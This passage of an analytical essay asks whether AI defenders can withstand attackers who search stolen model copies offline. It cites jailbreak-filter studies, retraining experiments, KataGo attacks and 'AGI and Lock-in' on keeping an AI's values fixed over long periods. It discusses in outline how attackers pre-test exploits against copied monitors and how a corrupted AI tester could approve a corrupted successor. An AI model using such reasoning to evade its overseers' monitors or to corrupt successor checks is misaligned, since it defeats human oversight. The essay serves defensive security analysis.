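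Some of the defences rarely or never changed the model in use. One generated new models only when it was idle, and another had a selection rule that always chose the same model. A third replaced its models after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such sent it the same input thousands of times, watched for changes in the answer and estimated that it replaced its models after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knew this could finish a search before the next replacement.

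The fourth defence, StratDef, chose among models of several types for each query. On two of the three datasets, an altered program that had fooled it once did so again only about 53% to 65% of the time. Against the other three moving defences, a program that had succeeded once did so again every time. Rashid and Such recommend using models of different types and changing them on a schedule that users can't influence. They tested altered lists of program features rather than working malware, so real attacks might be harder.

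### Patching language models

Developers can block known attacks on language models quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six published jailbreak methods. The researchers gave another language model one successful example of each, had it write about 1,000 imitations per method, and trained an input filter on the results. Averaged over three defended models, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same methods. It fell more than 15-fold for variants the filter had not seen, such as harmful requests written in a different code. Refusals of innocent requests rose only slightly.

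Most of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when they included the imitations. But they had chosen the test variants in advance, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated filter.

Frequent retraining can also help against attacks that spread gradually. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet and Chow, 2025) found that jailbreak detectors trained at one point in time did badly against later attacks. Retraining a detector every week on its own judgements, without new human labels, cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of innocent inputs. The method worked because *universal jailbreaks*, which can make a model answer almost any harmful request, changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up.

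An attacker who develops an exploit on a private copy doesn't give the owner those early examples. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. If the first live attempt causes such damage, the owner learns what to patch too late to prevent it.

Piet and Chow propose another way to detect new attacks, by checking whether an input makes a model answer requests already known to be harmful. If operators ran this check before letting the defender act, it might expose a privately developed jailbreak on its first use. It would be less useful against an exploit that works only for the attacker's particular request.

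### Retraining without a patch

A patch targets attacks the owner knows about or can imagine. Retraining the whole model might also disable unknown exploits by chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took small language models from 75 separate runs of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. There were three runs for each of 25 datasets. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, and tested all 150 versions on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

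Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. When they repeated only the safety training, 75.0% of the prompts that were reliable on one model were also reliable on the other. The figure fell to 60.9% for models pretrained separately on the same data, and to 58.7% when the data differed too.

These figures overstate the effect of retraining, because a prompt whose success rate fell from 90% to 85% would no longer count as reliable. Chang and colleagues also measured how often the most effective tenth of the prompts for each model worked on other models. These prompts worked 99.4% as often on models with new safety training as on the original, and 93.1% as often on models with new pretraining, so an attacker with a few strong prompts would lose very little.

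Repeated retraining doesn't necessarily reduce the odds further, either. If an owner trains a new model from scratch three times, the third is as similar to the original as the first was. The share of reliable prompts that carry over falls with each update only if the changes accumulate, so in this case it should stay near 61% instead of falling to 22%.

The study does support one part of Goodfellow's hope. Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining with the same data, code and random seed, but the new models were only slightly more similar to the originals than models trained with a different seed. Small variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations seem to be enough to produce a different model, so even an attacker who knew the full training recipe could not reproduce the new defender exactly. But repeating only the later stages of training gave models with almost the same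 weaknesses, so an attacker could still use a stolen copy to search for exploits against a defender updated this way.

These models had at most a billion weights, and the prompts came from public collections. An exploit tailored to one model's weights might be less likely to survive retraining than a prompt designed to work widely.

| Change to the defender | Attacks tested afterwards | Success rate, compared with before |
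|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on imitations of known jailbreaks (Peng and colleagues) | New attacks using the same methods | Less than 0.5% |
| The same filter | Variants it had not seen | Less than 7% |
| KataGo trained on positions from a ring attack (Tseng and colleagues) | The same adversary | About 5% |
| Safety training repeated (Chang and colleagues) | Each model's most effective tenth of prompts | 99% |
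| Pretraining and safety training repeated | Each model's most effective tenth of prompts | 93% |

*The systems and attacks differ, so the comparison is rough.*

Training against known attacks stops them far more effectively than retraining at random. But a private exploit that differs from all of them still works unless the training removes the wider weakness it depends on. Repairs to KataGo, for example, stopped particular ring attacks but left enough of the general weakness for new ones to succeed. Retraining at random can disable exploits the owner doesn't know about, but on Chang and colleagues' evidence it disables too few of them.

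### What updates cost

Each update can make the defender worse at its normal work. After nine rounds of repairs, Tseng and colleagues' defender lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits per move. An update could also change the values the defender is supposed to uphold.

Rebuilding a model can bring back old flaws. The professional player Ryan Li played Tseng and colleagues' transformer program using an opening pattern that had troubled earlier Go programs. According to the commentary in *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's developer had fixed this weakness by training it on specially constructed positions. The new program was not trained on those positions, and the weakness seems to have returned.

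Frequent updates also leave the owner less time to test each version. In the earlier illustration, where each side finds 90% of 20 flaws, the attacker has an 85% chance of finding at least one that the owner has not repaired. Suppose the owner updates twice as often, which halves the time to search each version, and each update replaces the old flaws with 20 new ones. The owner would find only 68% of the flaws, and the attacker's chance would rise to 99.9%. Even if the faster schedule also halved the attacker's search time, the chance would still be about 99%.

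An owner can reduce this burden by updating a small filter often and the main model rarely. Testing or withdrawing a filter is much easier than replacing the defender, and Peng and colleagues' patches and Piet and Chow's weekly retraining work this way. But the filter can hinder a private search only if the attacker doesn't have an up-to-date copy of it. The main model's old weaknesses also remain, so an attacker who gets past the latest filter can use exploits prepared years earlier.

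## Could an AI that must keep its values for centuries survive this kind of search?

Updating a defender to remove exploits can also change its values. That hardly matters for a spam filter, but it could defeat the purpose of an AI that exists to uphold fixed values. If the AI has to uphold them for centuries, attackers also have centuries to steal a copy and search it for exploits.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could nevertheless keep values stable for a very long time. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, it argues, people could build institutions that competently pursue any of a wide range of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

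### The case for values that last

Human institutions change partly because their leaders age, die and are replaced by people with other views. An institution run by AGI could store its goals in AI minds that never age, and start up the original mind whenever a new case needed judging. Finnveden and colleagues argue that digital error correction could protect these minds from random damage almost perfectly. If each of three copies of a stored bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time, and with five copies this falls to 0.001%. Keeping copies at many sites around the world would protect against fires and earthquakes.

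They are less confident that a working AI would keep its original goals, because it has to learn about the world, which might shift its values. They propose resetting the AI often to a tested state, having it test copies of itself, giving several copies different summaries of a hard case, and avoiding information that seems to corrupt it. The institution would also watch everyone else closely enough to prevent an overthrow.

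The essay does not consider an attacker who holds a copy of the AI, so we can only infer how its proposals would fare against one. Error correction would not help much. It would preserve the AI's vulnerabilities along with its values, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prevent changes that arise when a computer processes data correctly. An exploit can cause such changes because it is an input that the AI processes exactly as its weights dictate.

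An attacker also undermines their definition of an aligned AI, which allows for accidental mistakes but not for actions optimised to bring the institution down. An institution can absorb most accidents. But an attacker can search a copy of the AI for the worst possible mistake and then cause the AI to make it, so the mistake is optimised to do harm even though the AI didn't do the optimising.

### A small risk every year

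If the chance of a leak is *p* each year, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

A yearly risk of 0.1% becomes 9.5% over a century and 39% over 500 years, if the years are independent and the owner never replaces the AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, the yearly risk could be no more than about one in 10,000 for 500 years, or one in 20 million for a million years. Today's leading developers do not claim they can stop the most capable states from stealing their weights, so even 0.1% may be optimistic.

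Storing the AI at many sites makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 sites has an independent 0.1% chance of a leak each year, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.5% in one year and over 99% in 50 years.

The yearly risk of a leak could fall over time. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to invest in more. If a risk of 0.1% a year halved every century, the total chance of a leak would never exceed about 18%, however long the institution lasted. The early centuries would matter most, because thieves can duplicate a stolen copy and pass it on, and people born long after the theft can continue the search as long as the defender stays the same.

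### Resetting and testing the same mind

The idea of resetting an artificial mind to keep it loyal is older than modern language models. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied it to brain emulations, hypothetical software models that reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. The owner would save an emulation at a chosen moment and examine copies of it in staged situations. After each copy had worked for a short time, the owner would replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state, before its values had time to drift.

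Finnveden and colleagues propose the same for AGI. They note that frequent resets also leave less to test, because the AI can only receive shorter inputs between them. Daily resets would also stop an attacker who needs three weeks of conversation to change the AI's mind.

But each reset restores the same defender, so an exploit that can finish between two resets will work again after the next one, and the attacker's copy never goes out of date. Resets also erase accumulated memories that an outsider would struggle to reconstruct, which makes the live defender easier to imitate. The defender also forgets failed attacks unless a separate system records them.

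Self-testing is the defender's own offline search and has the limits already described. Finnveden and colleagues add that testers as capable as the AI under test could find and remove any clue that it is being tested. The AI would then behave in tests as it would in reality. This also helps an attacker. If the defender can't tell a test from a real situation, it can't tell an attacker's rehearsal from one either, so the copy's behaviour is a good guide to what the live defender will do.

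Some inputs are impractical to test. Finnveden and colleagues mention long histories that would take too much computation to simulate, and inputs that are hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the prime factors of a specific, very large number. They worry that a disloyal AI could misbehave only on such inputs. They would supervise the AI whenever one appeared, or use transparency tools to look for changes in its goals. A monitor that looks for goal changes can work without processing the argument that caused them. But an attacker who has also copied the monitor can check in advance whether an exploit sets it off.

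In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano estimates how much testing might be enough for a careful human overseer. A person who tries one query every 30 seconds during working hours can try about 200,000 a year. Christiano suspects that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. Ten testers could therefore match a check of 100 million random queries in somewhere between three weeks and five years. Christiano would feel "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million random queries contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰, but is unsure at what number attacks would begin to appear.

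An attacker with a copy of an AI could soon pass the lower figure. A thousand machines, each trying ten queries a second, would reach 100 million queries in under three hours and about 3 × 10¹³ in a century. Random search at that rate would fall far short of 10³⁰, but gradients or a trained attacking model could make each query far more effective than a random guess.

### Stolen minds

Writers on brain emulation have considered theft, mainly for the harm it would do to the stolen mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear thieves who might torture them, enslave them or expose their secrets. A thief could also study the copy at leisure to learn how to manipulate the original.

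Finnveden and colleagues describe how loyal testers might examine a digital human. The testers could hold thousands of separate conversations with copies of the person, some relaxed and some highly stressful. They could drug some copies or keep them in a simulated environment for years, while other programs checked their brain activity for signs of lying. Finnveden and colleagues think the conversations and simulations alone would give an excellent understanding of the person's goals and behaviour. A thief with a stolen copy could use the same methods to find out what would make the person betray those goals.

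Hanson suggests that emulations in unusual situations would suspect they were in a simulation, and would therefore be especially loyal. This would make crude attacks less likely to work. But the stolen copy would be just as suspicious, and the attacker could keep trying approaches on it until one seemed ordinary enough.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect the danger of emulation to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Openness about the technology should make it safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness. Their argument is about the technology, though, and is a much weaker reason to publish a particular mind that has to stay the same for centuries.

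### Asking several copies

For high-stakes decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies of the original AI and giving each a different summary that presents the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could compare conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. If their conclusions depend on the order of the arguments, the institution should suspect that the AI's values have drifted.

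Voting among copies works well against random failures. Christiano imagines people who each feel an irresistible urge to do harm one day in a million, and points out that two members of a large group would very rarely feel it at once. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group will persuade every other copy that hears it.

Different summaries might prevent the copies from failing together, much as a random choice of detector does. The attacker can respond as before by running the summarising process offline and looking for an argument that survives most versions of it. Suppose 11 copies decide by majority vote, and each is persuaded or not independently of the others. An argument with a 30% chance of persuading each copy would win the vote only 8% of the time, but one with a 70% chance would win 92% of the time.

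Christiano proposes a more ambitious use of many copies, which is to split each question into parts so small that no copy ever sees enough of the input to be vulnerable. The complexity of a query *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

where μ(*Q*) is the chance that a well-meaning person choosing queries at random would come up with it. Half the time, this person thinks of a random query, splits it into *N* parts and picks one. If a part *Q*′ could have come from any of several larger queries *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

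μ(*Q*′) > (μ(*Q*₁) + μ(*Q*₂) + …) / 2*N*.

If no single larger query accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the sum in brackets, the part is more probable than any larger query, and therefore simpler. With 16 parts, meeting this condition requires each part to leave out about five bits of information about the whole.

If the simplest attack on one copy is more complex than the smallest parts, the group can handle inputs that would defeat any single member. Christiano hopes that building groups out of groups would eventually leave no attack simple enough for anyone to find. Unlike voting, this would protect the defender even if an attacker had copied the whole group.

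Restricting the group to small questions makes it less capable. If no copy may read a whole French sentence, the group translates badly and might end up looking words up in a dictionary. Christiano also expects the definition of complexity to need replacing, and does not prove that the restricted group could still solve hard problems.

When the copies can't agree, Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution choose an option that is less than ideal but certainly not catastrophic. It could then build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome idea and keep it away in future, but those systems can't recognise an exploit that nobody has used yet. The cautious default is more useful, because an attacker who wants drastic action from the defender gains nothing by confusing the defender. However, an attacker who only wanted to paralyse the institution could trigger the default repeatedly.

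At the extreme, the institution could halt progress in philosophy and technology so that it never faced a dilemma it had not already considered. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could last millions of years because it could safely stagnate in this way. Stagnation would reduce the variety of ordinary cases, so testing could cover more of them, but an attacker could still invent as many different inputs as before.

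### Repairs that might change the values

A known exploit will keep working if the owner keeps restoring the AI to its tested state, so the owner has to change that state to remove the exploit. The earlier tests then no longer fully apply, and the change may alter the AI's values. Finnveden and colleagues propose having trusted versions of the AI test any replacement, but these tests would sometimes miss a change in values.

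A simple model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose each update has a chance ε of changing the AI's values without anyone noticing. A thief steals the current version with probability λ each year and needs *T* years on average to find an exploit. Each update makes stolen copies useless. If the owner makes *u* updates a year at random times, and the length of the search is also random, the thief finishes before the next update with probability 1/(1 + *uT*). The yearly rate of failure from either cause is then

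*h* = ε*u* + λ/(1 + *uT*),

and the chance of failure within 500 years is 1 − e^(−500*h*). The table uses ε = 0.01%, λ = 0.1% and *T* = 1.

| Updates | An update changes the values | An attacker uses a stolen copy | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 39% | 39% |
| Once a year | 5% | 22% | 26% |
| Twice a year | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Monthly | 45% | 4% | 47% |
| Weekly | 93% | 1% | 93% |

*Chance of each kind of failure within 500 years, in the illustrative model.*

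In the model, an AI updated twice a year, which is close to the best schedule, still fails 23% of the time. Updating also helps less in practice than in the model, because real exploits can survive many updates, as the ring attack on KataGo did.

Better tests would reduce ε and allow more frequent updates. But in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, Hanson (2011) argues that detecting and removing differences in values might take a lot of resources, because it is far from obvious that a large mind's values can be separated from the rest of it. He also argues that relying on brief copies of one saved mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn.

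*AGI and Lock-in* describes an arrangement that might ease the conflict. A central AI would interpret the institution's goals, and other AI systems would only need to follow its interpretations. The owner could then update those other systems often and the interpreter rarely or never. An attacker with a copy of the interpreter would still have a fixed target, but would have to reach it through the systems that prepare its briefings.

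### Stopping the search itself

None of these measures stops an attacker from searching in private, but a sufficiently powerful institution might. Finnveden and colleagues call an institution *dominant* if it has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its position. They argue that it could afford to assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall a long way. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody else could build weapons of mass destruction, create a rival power or escape into space.

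Preventing offline search would take a different kind of control, over the computers that can run the AI. An attacker needs the weights, enough computing power to run them, and privacy. If the institution controlled all the large computers, someone who stole the weights could do little with them, and any attempt to run them would risk discovery. The attacker would have to test exploits on the defending AI itself, where the attempts could be noticed.

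A ban on this kind of search might be harder to enforce than a ban on weapons, because a patient searcher needs only one computer that can run the copy, rather than materials and factories. If computing keeps getting cheaper, that computer will become smaller and easier to hide. Even if the institution halted progress in computing, it would still have to find the machines that already exist. The watchers could also be compromised, since an exploit that works on the defender may work on them if they have the same weights.

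Dominance rules out some ways a copy could leak, since an institution run entirely by loyal AI has no employees to bribe or blackmail. But a copy stolen before the institution took control would still help attackers, unless the defender has since changed.

The essay comes closest to this problem when it names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about dominance. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide trouble in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Offline search makes this much more worrying, because the other safeguards mostly slow attackers down, and even a very slow search may succeed over millions of years. If attackers can obtain copies, the argument for stability over such long periods depends heavily on the institution's power to stop them from using those copies.

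### Could a capable AI have no exploits?

A leak would do little harm if the defender had no serious exploits to find. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research non-profit FAR.AI, whose staff helped find the attacks on KataGo, estimated a 20% chance of solving the problem of exploitable AI systems before AI transforms the economy. It gave a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it.

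FAR.AI set a low bar for a solution. Attackers must have no practical way to cause a catastrophe, but a solution could still let them trick an AI into giving them 10% more in every trade. It could even let them divert most of the AI's resources for a while, provided that the harm was not permanent and they eventually ran out of exploits.

Part of the hopeful case is that companies and governments would have far more reason to fix vulnerable AI once much of the economy depended on it, and that AI could do some of the research. FAR.AI compares the problem with cryptography, where attackers and defenders were evenly matched for decades before defenders pulled ahead. An American encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, was still believed to be secure in practice in 2023.

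The pessimistic case is that advances in AI tend to help both attackers and defenders. FAR.AI would be surprised if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but thinks they might well fall to attacks invented in between. Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreak success depends on the capability gap between attacker and defender, which fits this view. Human intelligence does not prevent manipulation either, since cults have persuaded people to give up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives.

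FAR.AI expects a volatile situation if even superintelligent systems stay vulnerable. AI systems might exploit each other constantly, or hold back for fear of retaliation. Deterrence would be unstable because digital attacks are often hard to attribute. The systems might instead agree to modify themselves so that they could not attack one another, though verifying this could be difficult. Or one system might become strong enough to defend itself against all the others, much like the dominant institution Finnveden and colleagues describe.

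Perfect resistance is possible in very narrow tasks. A program that works through every continuation of noughts and crosses can never lose, so having a copy doesn't help an opponent beat it. Nobody can check a general-purpose AI that exhaustively, but the owner might be able to protect a few critical decisions with programs that simple.

### From a momentary error to a lasting change

A defender can obey a hostile instruction once and be the same as before after a reset. The error lasts only if it changes something the reset leaves alone, such as the saved state, a permanent memory or the outside world. An AI that keeps learning while in use could learn to resist new attacks, but FAR.AI warns that attackers could then cause lasting errors by influencing its training data.

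The most dangerous moment may be when the AI approves its own replacement. A corrupted tester could pass a corrupted successor, whose saved state would become the new standard. From then on, every reset would restore the attacker's values, and error correction would preserve them.

Values might be easier to attack than they seem. An attacker can easily check whether a copy now endorses the new values or acts on them, and so knows when a search has succeeded. The defender has no equally clear way to tell manipulation from a good argument. An AI that has complicated values or is unsure what is right is probably at a greater disadvantage than one with a simple goal, because it has more reason to listen to arguments.

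To reverse a corruption, the institution needs an intact earlier version of the defender that the defender cannot overwrite. It also needs someone who has not been exposed to the exploit to notice the change and still have the power to undo it. Finnveden and colleagues provide for some of this by letting a few unaffected AI systems raise the alarm and have all the others reset if an argument corrupts most of the systems that examine it.

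A delay before major decisions take effect would give those systems time to act. If a daily check has an independent 20% chance of catching a bad decision, 30 days of checks would catch it 99.9% of the time. But if the exploit fools the checker every time, 30 checks are no better than one. Checkers should therefore look at the proposed action and see as little as possible of the argument for it, much like the supervisors in *AGI and Lock-in* who judge an AI's output without engaging deeply with its input.

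Some actions can't be undone, such as deleting every archive or giving a rival control of the military. A simple program outside the AI could refuse to delete the archives, whoever gave the order. But if the owner extended that rule to every change of values, nobody could correct values that turned out to be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If an AI counts the votes or weighs the moral arguments, an attacker with a copy of it could search that copy for exploits.
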